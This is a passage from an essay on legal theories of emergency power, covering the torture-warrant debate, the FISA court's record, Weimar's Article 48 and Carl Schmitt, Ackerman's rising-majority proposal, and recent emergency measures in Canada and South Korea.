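Both have a point, but they assume that someone will prosecute. An Israeli interrogator who knew that 1,300 complaints had led to no indictments had no reason to ask himself whether he was willing to go to prison. Scarry's test works only where the threat of prosecution is credible, and that depends on prosecutors, who often sympathise with the interrogator.

### Too slow to be careful

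Allen, a political scientist, finds a contradiction in the proposal. Dershowitz justifies torture warrants by cases in which a bomb will soon go off, but he also promises that officials will gather strong evidence and that judges will examine it closely, which takes time. A faster procedure would mean thinner evidence or less qualified judges. The American Civil Liberties Union has made a similar argument about targeted killing. It rejects prior warrants because the government may act only when there is no time for a court to weigh the evidence.

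American surveillance law deals with this by letting the attorney general approve a wiretap immediately in an emergency and apply to a judge within seven days. If the judge refuses, the government has to stop and usually cannot use what it heard. The same arrangement for torture would lose the main advantage Dershowitz claims for warrants, because the judge would review the act only after the harm was done.

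Allen also doubts how much the judge could know. Officials would need to have the right person, that person would need to have the information, and the information would have to be reliable and arrive in time to be useful. During Algeria's war of independence from France, police in Algiers caught a man placing a bomb at the gasworks and feared that there was a second. Paul Teitgen, a senior French official there, refused to authorise torture, and no second bomb exploded. Teitgen could not have known that he was right, and a judge reading the police file would probably have signed a torture warrant.

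There is some historical evidence for each side. Dershowitz cites England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when the Privy Council, the monarch's advisers, issued warrants for torture in particular cases. Allen answers that the English practice was brief and never became part of the ordinary justice system. In France torture did become part of that system, and it lasted much longer. Israel is the nearest modern comparison. Under the Landau guidelines senior officers had to approve the use of force, and critics found that its use was widespread. Dershowitz counts the Israeli case partly in favor of openness, because the commission's published report gave the Supreme Court something to strike down, though the Court took twelve years to do so.

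### The record of a secret warrant court

The United States already has a court that issues secret warrants. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists. Its judges meet in private and usually hear only from the government.

Scarry wrote in 2004 that the court had declined only one of an estimated 25,000 requests in 25 years. The Justice Department's annual reports list fewer than 19,000 approvals by the end of 2004 and four refusals, all in 2003. These figures barely weaken her point that judges who refuse almost no requests are unlikely to restrain interrogators.

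Dershowitz anticipated this objection and answered that the approval rate doesn't count the applications officials never make because they expect a judge to refuse. In August 2001 the FBI was holding Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school. It did not ask the court for permission to search his computer, because its lawyers thought they would lose. This is good evidence that a warrant requirement can deter officials. But Moussaoui was a member of al-Qaeda, so other critics of torture warrants cite his case to show that the requirement also deters officials from necessary acts.

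In another reply from the court, Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told the Senate in 2013 that the published statistics left out changes made before the government filed its final application. His staff counted these changes for three months and found substantive ones in 24.4% of cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now publishes a fuller count. For 2018 it reported 1,318 applications, of which the judges granted 985 as submitted, modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 entirely. The judges therefore modified or refused at least part of about a quarter of the applications, although they refused only 2.3% entirely.

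These figures make the court look more attentive than its reputation suggests, but they don't show whether the facts in the applications were true. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's election campaign. The judges had approved all four. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the supporting files for four of them, and he found errors or unsupported statements in all of the remaining 25. A judge who hears only one side cannot easily discover what that side has left out, and a judge asked for a torture warrant would have the same difficulty and less time to decide.

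A secret court also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what officials are doing. From 2006 its judges approved the collection of records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned about only when Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute had never allowed the collection. The executive can also bypass the court, as the Bush administration did when it wiretapped without the court's warrants after September 2001. According to The New York Review of Books, Richard Posner, a prominent federal judge, considered this constitutional.

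The approval rate also affects whether Dershowitz is right that another level of review cannot increase torture. Suppose that under a complete ban, ten interrogators a year would break the law and ninety more would like to but fear prison. If all hundred apply for warrants, judges must refuse more than ninety to bring the total below ten. Kreimer thinks interrogators would apply almost indiscriminately, because an official who failed to ask could be blamed for the next attack. Dershowitz would answer that the fear of prison is imaginary and that far more than ten already act in secret. If he is right, warrants could reduce the total even with lenient judges. The argument therefore depends on how many officials the ban now deters, which nobody has measured.

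### Damage to the rest of the law

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, would object even if warrants did reduce the number of victims. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2004), he calls the ban on torture a legal archetype, meaning a rule that stands for the purpose of a whole body of law, in this case the commitment to break the link between law and brutality. Lawyers rely on the ban when they argue about lesser kinds of violence. In *Rochin v. California* (1952), for example, the United States Supreme Court threw out evidence that police had obtained by having a suspect's stomach pumped, because the methods were "too close to the rack and the screw". If judges could authorise torture in some cases, the comparison would lose its force.

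Dershowitz accepts that the main disadvantage of his proposal is that a warrant would legitimise a horrible practice, but he thinks it worse to legitimise a general habit of ignoring what officials do off the books. To those who fear a lasting precedent, he answers that *Korematsu* became notorious because the Supreme Court approved the removal of Japanese Americans, and that the decision now serves as a warning. That took decades, though, and a ruling on torture might never become notorious if the public approved of it.

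Waldron's argument is about what the law may permit. *Heaven*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that his argument leaves open whether an official might be justified in acting outside the law. Gross starts from that possibility.

### Outlaw and forgive

In *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?* (2004), Gross defends an absolute legal ban on torture but accepts that officials may still break it in a catastrophic case. He and Dershowitz agree that refusing to discuss torture will not make it disappear, and both want officials to be open about it. But under Dershowitz's proposal, an official with a warrant would know before acting that the torture was lawful, whereas Gross relies on the official's uncertainty at that point to confine torture to extraordinary dangers.

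Gross admits that he may be trying to have it both ways, since he supports an absolute ban on torture partly because he expects it not to be absolute in practice. He concludes that most people believe, and hope, that officials would torture in a genuine catastrophe. The law professor Michael Froomkin, who reprinted the conclusion in *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004), agreed with much of the article but wrote that this last line worried him.

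This approach would also worry anyone who expects the ban to deter officials. Eric Posner, the judge's son, and Adrian Vermeule, both law professors, call it "outlaw and forgive". Their *Should coercive interrogation be legal?* (2006) argues that once officials know forgiveness is available, they will come to see it as part of the law, and the ban will weaken. In Opinio Juris' *Coercive Interrogation* (2007), they cited a poll in which 63% of Americans thought torture of suspected terrorists could be justified at least in rare cases, a result that could make an official fairly hopeful that a jury would be lenient.

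Posner and Vermeule would regulate coercive interrogation the way the law regulates police shootings. Rules would state in advance when officers may use it and what they may do. Officers who followed the rules in good faith would have immunity, and those who broke them in bad faith would face punishment. They ask why nobody proposes to ban police shootings and let officers seek pardons, if that approach is better for coercive interrogation.

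One answer is that a police officer normally shoots someone who poses an immediate threat, often in front of witnesses, and a death is hard to conceal. An interrogator controls the prisoner and may be the only other person who knows what happened. Rules are harder to enforce there, as the years under the Landau guidelines suggest. The Convention against Torture is another obstacle. Marty Lederman, a former Justice Department lawyer, replied to Posner and Vermeule that the United States would become the first country to breach it openly.

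Israel's record after 1999 makes their prediction about forgiveness look stronger, because the act stayed illegal and prosecutors excused it every time. Gross can object that Israel did not follow his model, since no interrogator publicly admitted a crime and no legislature or jury ever gave a verdict. That is true, but the Israeli judges did not choose to have the cases closed without trial either. This happened because prosecutors decide who goes to trial, as they do in most countries.

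Dershowitz later moved some way towards Gross. In a 2004 article for the Los Angeles Times, he suggested requiring the president's explicit approval. In a 2006 radio interview, reported in NHPR's *Rules Should Govern Torture, Dershowitz Says*, he wanted the president to sign a statement "taking responsibility for breaking the law". Such a warrant would be an advance confession, giving the public in Gross's model the record it otherwise lacks, though the president could still classify it. Unless a statute added immunity, the president would still have to wait for a verdict. The interrogator would be no better protected than a German pilot acting on Jung's word.

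## Weimar Germany's emergency article and Carl Schmitt's state of exception

Dershowitz and Gross disagree about when somebody should judge an official who breaks a fundamental rule, but both assume that somebody can. Carl Schmitt argued that in a real emergency nobody can judge the person who decides what to do. He developed this argument in the early 1920s, when the president of Germany's new Weimar Republic relied heavily on an emergency power in the constitution. By 1933 that power had helped Adolf Hitler destroy the republic, and lawyers still cite it as a warning against legalised emergency powers.

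### What Article 48 allowed

The constitution of August 1919 had an elected parliament, the Reichstag, and a president whom voters elected directly for seven years. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, right-wing politicians wanted the president to check the legislature. Article 48 of the constitution let him use the army to make a German state carry out its legal duties. It also let him take the measures necessary to restore public order and security when these were "seriously disturbed or endangered", as GHDI's *The Weimar Constitution* translates it.

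To restore order, the president could temporarily suspend seven rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association, and property. The article on personal liberty entitled prisoners to know by the next day who had ordered their detention and why, and to object to it. They lost these protections when the president suspended that article.

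The chancellor or another minister had to countersign every decree. The president had to inform the Reichstag without delay, and it could annul his measures by a simple majority. The article left the details to a later statute, which the Reichstag never passed. No law therefore specified what counted as a serious disturbance, how long a measure could last, or whether the president could make ordinary legislation by decree, though in practice presidents assumed that they could.

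Other articles gave the president ways around the Reichstag's apparent final say. He appointed and dismissed the chancellor whose signature he needed, and he could dissolve the Reichstag and call an election. The Reichstag could ask the voters to remove him if two-thirds of its members agreed, but the deputies lost their seats if the voters kept him.

### From Ebert's decrees to the Reichstag fire

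The republic's first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, invoked the article 136 times before his death in 1925. Many of his measures targeted armed uprisings. In October 1923 he sent troops into Saxony and Thuringia to remove Communists from the state governments, because their party was secretly planning a revolution. During the hyperinflation he also used the article for economic measures, which had less to do with public order. But he acted in agreement with the cabinet and parliament, and the republic survived.

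Friedrich Ebert's successor as president, the former field marshal Paul von Hindenburg, used Article 48 against parliament. In July 1930 the Reichstag voted down a financial bill from Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who had no majority, and Hindenburg issued the bill as an emergency decree. On 18 July the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and eight days later, while no parliament was sitting, he issued a revised decree.

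In the election that September the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The new Reichstag could have annulled Brüning's decrees too, but the Social Democrats feared that bringing him down would help the Nazis further, so they mostly tolerated him. Decrees gradually replaced legislation:

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
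| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

On 20 July 1932 Hindenburg used Article 48 to depose the government of Prussia, the state where about three-fifths of Germans lived. Its Social Democratic ministers had lost their majority in April and were staying on as caretakers. The new chancellor, Franz von Papen, took over as commissioner for Prussia and gained control of its police. He justified the takeover by pointing to the street fighting between Nazis and Communists, which had killed 18 people in Altona three days earlier. But his own government had helped to cause the violence, which had grown since it lifted a ban on the Nazi stormtroopers in June.

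The Prussian ministers went to the State Court, which decided disputes between the central government and the states, rather than resist by force. On 25 October the court ruled that Prussia had not neglected its duties, so the president had no right to act on that ground. But it accepted that public order was in serious danger and that he could temporarily transfer the ministers' powers to a commissioner. The ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the federal chamber of the states, while Papen, who had by then been running Prussia for three months, kept control of the police.

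Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag two days later. On 27 February an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building. The cabinet blamed the Communists, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under Article 48. It suspended all seven rights that the article let the president suspend "until further notice" and let the central government take over powers of the states. No elected parliament was sitting to annul it. The police arrested thousands of the government's opponents, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

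The Enabling Act was separate from the Fire Decree. The Reichstag passed it on 23 March by 444 votes to 94 as an amendment to the constitution, which required two-thirds of the members to be present and two-thirds of those present to agree. It let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Fire Decree had still helped to produce the majority, because the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding at the time of the vote. A sunset clause would have ended the Act in April 1937, but a Reichstag made up of Nazis and their guests renewed it.

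### Whoever decides on the exception

Schmitt's *Dictatorship*, published in German in 1921, distinguishes two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator receives a commission to rescue the existing constitution. He may set laws aside to do so, but his task ends when order returns. The model is the dictator of the Roman Republic, whom the consuls appointed for no more than six months. A sovereign dictator wants to replace the constitution and claims to act for the people, who are about to adopt a new one. Schmitt's examples included the National Convention of the French Revolution. He considered the German president under Article 48 to be a commissarial dictator.

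A year later Schmitt opened *Political Theology* with the sentence that made him famous: "Sovereign is he who decides on the state of exception". He argued, roughly, that legal rules presuppose a normal situation in which people can apply them. Nobody can describe in advance every danger that might end that situation, or what it would take to restore it, so a constitution can at most indicate who may act. Somebody must then decide whether the danger is extreme and what to do about it, and no rule determines either answer. For Schmitt, whoever makes those decisions holds the highest power in the state, whatever powers the constitution gives parliament or the people.

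A commissarial dictator who decides for himself when his task is finished can extend it for as long as he likes, which makes him hard to distinguish from a sovereign dictator. Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, suspects that Schmitt himself did not think the distinction could work in practice.

Schmitt argued that law does not control what governments do in extreme emergencies, and that the executive should have this freedom. He thought that the central task of politics was to tell the state's friends from its enemies, and that judges and parliaments could not act decisively enough to do it. A reader can accept much of his description of emergencies and still want to restrain the executive as far as possible.

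The description also goes further than the argument for it justifies. A word like "emergency" has to stay vague because no statute can list every danger, but a constitution can still require a second person to confirm the emergency, set a date on which the powers end, or forbid certain acts whatever the danger. Article 48's phrase "seriously disturbed or endangered" could cover almost anything, but counting the Reichstag's votes on 18 July 1930 required no special discretion.

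Schmitt could answer that such limits work only if somebody enforces them, and that in a crisis the executive controls the troops. Chief Justice Taney's marshal, for example, was turned away at the gate of Fort McHenry. But this claim about power is sometimes false, because whether soldiers and civil servants obey an order can depend on whether they believe it is legal.

### Schmitt as the government's lawyer

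Schmitt was one of the lawyers who defended the takeover of Prussia before the State Court in October 1932. He argued that the president, as guardian of the constitution, had to be able to judge whether a state was failing in its duties. The court did not fully accept this. It examined the charge against Prussia for itself and rejected it, which is some evidence against the view that no judge can review such a decision. But the ruling left Papen in control, which suggests that a review can change very little.

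Earlier that year Schmitt had published a book warning that a party hostile to the constitution could use legal means to win power and then shut out its rivals. His defenders cite it as evidence that he wanted a strong president to keep the Nazis out. But he joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, and that summer the Prussian government, by then under Hermann Göring, made him a state councillor.

At the end of June 1934 Hitler had at least 85 people killed without trial, including leaders of the stormtroopers and the previous chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher. Schmitt defended the killings in an article called "The Führer Protects the Law". He argued that a true leader is also a judge, so Hitler's actions were themselves justice and no court had to examine them. In 1936 Schmitt organised a conference against Jewish influence on German law. He lost his party posts soon afterwards, when the SS attacked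 him as an opportunist, but he kept his professorship until 1945. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* gives his support for the Nazis as the main reason scholars still disagree about the value of his work.

Schmitt's conduct shows how little his theory offered anyone who wanted to object to a particular decision. If the sovereign's decision creates the legal order, the law has no standard for judging that decision wrong. His conduct does not, however, refute his description of emergencies.

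### A difficulty for both designs

If Schmitt is right, the conditions attached to a legalised emergency power do little to limit it, because the official who benefits from the power also decides whether they are met. The statute would merely make that decision look lawful. Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, proposed eleven criteria in 1948 for keeping dictatorship constitutional. One was that nobody should be able to declare the emergency that gives him his powers. As Dyzenhaus points out, Rossiter's greatest example of a constitutional dictator was Lincoln, who violated this criterion by appointing himself.

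Gross's model has a related difficulty, because it needs a legislature, court or electorate that is independent of the official and strong enough to punish him. For Schmitt, such a body exists only as long as the sovereign allows it, since the sovereign can decide that the danger is not over and that it is too early to judge the official.

In July 1930 the Reichstag used its legal power to reject an emergency decree, and President Hindenburg, who had issued the decree, dissolved the Reichstag. Chancellor Papen went further in September 1932. He brought a signed dissolution order into the chamber, but Göring, who was presiding, ignored him and held a vote. The deputies voted 512 to 42 to withdraw confidence in Papen and annul one of his decrees. The government declared the vote invalid because Papen had already put the order on Göring's desk.

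But neither dissolution permanently removed parliament's power to annul decrees. Hindenburg held an election within sixty days, as required, and the new parliament could have annulled every decree if its majority had agreed on what should replace them. Schmitt's theory explains why the president could delay parliament's judgment, but not why the deputies who met in October 1930 let his decrees stand, which had more to do with their fear of the Nazis.

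### Dyzenhaus's reply to Schmitt and to Gross

Dyzenhaus, who began his career with a study of South African judges under apartheid, rejects the premise that law cannot govern emergencies. He distinguishes the rule of law from what he calls rule by law. A government practises rule by law if a statute permits what it does. The rule of law also requires that judges can check the government's actions against principles such as fairness and equal treatment.

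Some statutes create what David Dyzenhaus calls a legal black hole, in which officials are free of any legal control. Others create a grey hole, where a prisoner might get a hearing but cannot effectively contest the government's case against him. Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes do more harm, because a little legal procedure conceals the lack of protection. The State Court's ruling on Prussia comes close to creating a grey hole, since Papen kept control of the police and could now say that a court had approved.

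Dyzenhaus believes that a legislature can avoid both kinds of hole if it writes emergency statutes that judges can supervise. In support he cites judges who read harsh laws narrowly. In the early 1960s a South African statute let the police hold people for up to ninety days for interrogation. One prisoner was Albie Sachs, later a judge of the country's Constitutional Court. Two judges in Cape Town held that taking away his books would be punishment, and that parliament could not have meant to punish a man who had not been convicted. The highest court overruled them in 1964, following a 1942 British decision that had let a minister detain people on his own word. Dyzenhaus thinks the 1964 ruling helped convince the security forces that they could torture prisoners with impunity.

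The Cape Town judges decided differently under the same statute, so the law did not compel the result. This is a fair answer to the claim that judges have no choice in an emergency, but a weaker one to Schmitt, who could point out that the government had promoted its own supporters to the highest court and that they had prevailed. Dyzenhaus himself calls the record of judges in emergencies "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous".

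A better example for him is the British case about foreign terrorism suspects in Belmarsh prison. In December 2004 the House of Lords held that detaining them indefinitely was discriminatory, because the government did not detain British citizens who posed the same threat. Only one of the judges in the majority, Lord Hoffmann, doubted that there was an emergency. The court could not strike down the statute, but Parliament replaced the detention power within three months. The judges therefore constrained the government's response to an emergency without deciding whether there was one.

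Dyzenhaus argues that Gross gives up on law too early. By accepting that officials must sometimes act outside the law, Gross accepts Schmitt's claim that law cannot govern an emergency. Officials will also come to expect an act of indemnity, so the threat of punishment will fade. In later work, Gross has suggested that the power to act illegally might be part of the constitution itself. He admits that this would make it a legal power to ignore all legal limits.

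### Admitting a violation and denying that there was one

Gross agrees with Schmitt that nobody can foresee every emergency and that constitutional limits have seldom held governments back. But Gross (2000) criticised Schmitt's theory in *The Normless and Exceptionless Exception*, three years before he published his own model. He thinks Schmitt's exception has no norm to limit it and leaves no normal situation outside it, because the sovereign can always declare another exception.

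*Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* notes that critics often describe theorists like Gross as Schmittians in disguise, although these theorists draw mainly on Locke. Schmitt would not have linked Locke to their ideas, because he took him for a liberal who believed in law and had no theory of acting outside it.

Dyzenhaus considers it inconsistent of Gross to bring the law back once the emergency is over. But bringing it back is what separates Gross from Schmitt, whose sovereign has broken no law and so needs no pardon or indemnity.

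After the killings of June 1934, the German cabinet used its powers under the Enabling Act to enact a one-sentence law on 3 July declaring the measures taken lawful as self-defence of the state. The law resembles an act of indemnity, but nobody had admitted a crime and no independent body had voted on it. The government that had ordered the killings also approved them, a more extreme version of Governor Eyre's assent to his own indemnity.

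President Donald Trump expressed the same idea in general terms on 15 February 2025, when he posted on Truth Social: "He who saves his Country does not violate any Law." The saying is often attributed to Napoleon. Taken literally, it means that someone who acts to save the country has nothing to admit or ask forgiveness for, and he is also the one who says that the country needed saving. The post is better evidence of an attitude than of a legal doctrine, because it was a single line that mentioned no particular act, and the administration's lawyers continued to argue in court that its measures were legal.

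Dyzenhaus and Gross are closer on this point than their dispute suggests. Dyzenhaus would rather have a government openly claim to be acting outside the law than have judges pretend that its actions are legal. He also thinks that judges who cannot uphold the rule of law in an emergency should say so publicly. But unlike Gross, he refuses to recommend illegal action as a plan.

### Did Weimar fail because the power was legal?

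Gross can cite Weimar as proof of the danger of letting a constitution authorise emergency measures. Legality did make it easier for Hindenburg's chancellors to use such measures. The Prussian ministers went to court partly because the decree that removed them had a legal basis, and in 1933 civil servants and judges could tell themselves that they were applying a valid decree. An openly illegal order might have met more resistance.

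Ebert used Article 48 more often than Hindenburg did between 1930 and 1932, yet the republic survived his presidency. The difference was that Ebert had parliament's support and wanted to preserve the constitution. A constitution can require parliamentary support, but under Article 48 a decree stayed in force unless a majority voted against it. Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, has proposed instead that emergency powers should lapse unless the legislature renews them at short intervals, with a larger majority each time. Few of the decrees of 1931 and 1932 would have lasted long under such a rule.

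Dyzenhaus argues that a president who ignores ordinary limits will also ignore the ones Ackerman proposes, and that Ackerman relies on the courts to object even though he thinks courts fail in emergencies. The first point is a serious objection in Hitler's case but less so in Hindenburg's, because Hindenburg mostly respected the letter of the constitution. He used the powers it gave him to dissolve parliament and to choose chancellors who had no majority. With fewer powers, he would have had to break the law openly or negotiate. The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution took this view and left the president with little power.

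Better checks on emergency powers could not have created a majority willing to govern. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag. They could block any law, but they would never have formed a government together. If decrees had lapsed automatically, Germany might have had no budget during the depression. Many historians also attribute the republic's collapse more to the depression, and to the conservatives who thought they could control Hitler, than to anything in the constitution.

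The missing checks therefore explain much of what happened between 1930 and 1932, when the president was still following the rules, but less of what happened after Hitler took office. Gross's model would probably not have done better. If Hindenburg had broken the law in 1932 and asked the public to judge him, he would have been appealing to voters who had just given most Reichstag seats to parties opposed to the republic.

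## Constitutional emergency powers in use: Canada, South Korea and the United States

Canada, South Korea and the United States have all recently used emergency powers under laws that give the legislature a say, and courts in all three have since ruled on what the executive did. No country has adopted Bruce Ackerman's proposal that emergency powers should lapse unless legislators renew them by increasingly large majorities.

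### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman (2004) feared a cycle in which politicians answer an attack with repressive laws, terrorists strike again a few years later, and the laws become harsher. He thought such attacks could cause panic but not destroy the state, and that a democratic government would lose public support if it insisted that ordinary law applied unchanged. His emergency regime would let the government reassure people that it was preventing a second strike, mainly by detaining suspects for a limited time on less evidence than the law normally requires. The state would compensate innocent detainees for the time they lost.

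Ackerman took his inspiration from the Roman Republic. The consuls who appointed a dictator could not choose themselves, so they had a reason to resist the idea unless Rome really needed one. He counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom broke the six-month limit. But he thought it would be odd to replace an experienced president just when a crisis began, so he relies on a series of votes instead:

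| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | House (435) | Senate (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President acts alone | One week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | – | – |
| First authorisation | Two or three months | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| First renewal | Two months | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Second renewal | Two months | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Each later renewal | Two months | 80% | 348 | 80 |

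The last two columns apply the percentages to the United States Congress and assume that every member votes. After about seven months, 21 senators could end an emergency that the other 79 wanted to continue.

Ackerman expects the later votes to change how a president behaves from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers sparingly and to discipline officials who abuse them. Repeated votes also let a legislator who supported the emergency twice, when people were frightened, vote against it the third time without looking soft on terrorism.

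A president who needs opposition votes also has a motive to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give the committees immediate access to all government documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority would pick the one it disliked least. The committees would report to the legislature before every renewal, in secret if necessary.

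He would also require a new emergency to win the same high majority as the old one, so that a president couldn't avoid the requirement by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another the next day. The required majority would then fall step by step, every two months.

Ackerman's scheme lets a determined minority end a justified emergency or demand concessions for its votes. He accepts this because he expects repeated attacks to produce large majorities without much persuasion. He wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the exact figures.

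Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reject any separate emergency regime. They criticize a fashion for setting the Constitution aside in times of danger, whether to save the country or to save the Constitution from distortion. This criticism applies to Gross and Tushnet as well as Ackerman. They want lawyers and judges to keep arguing about each measure in ordinary constitutional terms. Once a vote has put the country under different rules, an official can cite the vote instead of explaining why a particular person is detained. The weakness of their position is that the judges in *Korematsu* argued in ordinary constitutional terms but still approved the removal of Japanese Americans.

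David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer who then taught at Georgetown, objects to what the votes would authorise. *The Priority of Morality* (Cole 2004) argues that detaining people without suspicion to calm the public uses them as a means to "a dubious public relations end". Cole also doubts that it would work, because nobody should feel safer when the police lock up people they have no reason to suspect. A legislature could answer much of this by keeping Ackerman's votes and requiring real grounds for every detention. It would be harder to protect the people whom the police suspect first. Ackerman concedes that his rising majorities might not do much for Arab and Muslim Americans after 2001, because those groups had so few votes in Congress. In his reply, *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman 2004), he still saw a permanent and broad loss of fundamental rights as the larger danger.

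### Canada: a power with a compulsory inquiry

Canada's Emergencies Act grants the government emergency powers in advance and requires that their use be judged afterward. Parliament passed it in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, under which Canadian governments had interned Japanese Canadians during the Second World War and arrested almost 500 people in Quebec in October 1970.

The cabinet can declare a public order emergency only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to the security of Canada. Parliament took the definition of such a threat from the statute that governs the country's security service. The relevant part covers serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose. The threat must also amount to a national emergency, meaning an urgent, critical and temporary situation that either endangers Canadians and exceeds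 a province's capacity to cope, or seriously threatens the country's sovereignty or security. It must also be a situation that no other Canadian law is enough to deal with.

The cabinet must ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration within seven sitting days. Either house can end it by a simple majority, and it lapses after thirty days unless the cabinet and Parliament extend it. Within sixty days of the end, the cabinet must set up an inquiry into why it declared the emergency and how it used the powers. The report must reach Parliament within 360 days. Gross relies on officials to start the process of judgment by confessing, whereas the Act requires the Canadian government to start it.

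In late January 2022, truck drivers and other opponents of pandemic rules occupied the centre of Ottawa with their vehicles. Others blocked border crossings, including the bridge between Windsor and Detroit. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's cabinet invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. According to the Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Carney government asks Supreme Court of Canada to overturn Emergencies Act ruling*, the cabinet banned specified protests nationwide and required banks to freeze accounts without a judge's authorisation. The foundation challenged the measures in court, but nobody contests these facts. Banks froze about 280 accounts.

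The police cleared the capital over the following weekend. On 21 February the House of Commons confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151, and two days later the cabinet revoked it. The Senate was still debating, so it never voted.

The Commons majority was 55%, enough for a first authorisation under Ackerman's scheme but not for any renewal. The vote may also overstate how many members thought the emergency was real. Trudeau had hinted that he would treat a defeat as a loss of confidence in his government, and one of his own MPs said he would otherwise have voted no. In a parliamentary system, a vote on emergency powers can easily turn into a vote on who governs. Ackerman's higher thresholds for renewal would partly fix this, because a government would need support from parties that would be happy to see it fall.

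The inquiry was more thorough than the debate. Paul Rouleau, an appeal court judge, held six weeks of public hearings in the autumn of 2022 and questioned Trudeau, his ministers, police chiefs and the protest's organisers. The director of the security service testified that his agency had found no threat to the security of Canada as defined in its own statute. He had still advised Trudeau to invoke the Act, because he understood that the definition could be broader under the Act. The government would not publish the legal advice behind this reading. In February 2023 Rouleau reluctantly concluded that the cabinet had met the threshold, but added that reasonable and informed people could reach the opposite conclusion.

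In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the Canadian cabinet had acted unreasonably and beyond its powers when it invoked the Emergencies Act in 2022. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in January 2026. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports the judges' view that Parliament had used "narrowly defined terms" because of earlier abuses under the War Measures Act. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) points out that the appeal ruling was unusual, since courts in Britain and its former colonies have generally deferred to governments that declare an emergency.

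Mark Carney's government, which took office in 2025, asked the Supreme Court of Canada to overturn the ruling. The court agreed to hear the appeal on 22 October 2026, according to *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a statement by the CCLA, the civil liberties association that won in the lower courts. The government's lawyers argue that the judges were "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", paNOW's *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports.

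They have a point, which Mosley acknowledged when he wrote that he might have agreed with the ministers if he had been at the table with them at the time. But the main dispute is about what the statute means, and the meaning of "threat to the security of Canada" did not become clearer after the trucks left. If a cabinet could widen the definition whenever its security service finds that the facts do not meet it, the threshold would do little to limit when the cabinet could declare an emergency.

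The Act guarantees a judgment but provides for almost no punishment. Ministers and officials who act in good faith are immune from lawsuits, although the state can still be liable. Trudeau lost nothing directly when the courts ruled against him. Gross would say that a minister with so little at stake has too little reason to hesitate. Immunity may make witnesses more candid because they have less to fear, but the government still kept its legal advice secret. Canada's experience therefore supports compulsory inquiries more strongly than personal immunity. The Act was used only once in 34 years, which suggests that ministers did not see it as an easy option, though few crises in those years would have tempted them to use it.

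The timing is less satisfactory, because the emergency lasted nine days and Canadians still do not have a final ruling on its legality more than four years later. Another government that wanted to use the Act now would have to guess which reading of the threshold the courts will uphold.

### South Korea: six hours of martial law

South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol declared emergency martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. No president had done so for 44 years. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, and Yoon accused them of paralysing the government and plotting rebellion.

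Article 77 of South Korea's constitution permits martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. The cabinet must deliberate first, and the president must notify the National Assembly without delay and lift martial law if a majority of all its members demands it (Umeda, 2024, *FALQs*). Under emergency martial law, the government may restrict free speech, the press and public meetings, and may waive warrant requirements. The article does not authorize the government to suspend the assembly.

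Yoon's commanders still tried to stop the assembly's work. According to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*, their first decree banned all political activity, including the assembly's. Soldiers landed in the grounds by helicopter and broke windows to enter the main building, while police blocked the gates. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, Yoon ordered the commander of the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside" before enough members arrived for a vote. Verfassungsblog's *When Democracy Prevails* (2024) describes how some legislators climbed over the walls where they saw no police.

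At about one in the morning, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. They needed 151 votes. Soldiers started to withdraw within minutes, but Yoon did not lift martial law until about half past four.

That delay exposed a gap in Article 77, which obliges the president to comply but sets no deadline. The Asia Business Daily describes a scholarly argument that martial law should end automatically some time after the assembly's demand. South Korea's Supreme Court has rejected this and holds that martial law continues until the president lifts it. So for three and a half hours, martial law could end only if the president, who had just sent soldiers into the assembly, obeyed the assembly's demand.

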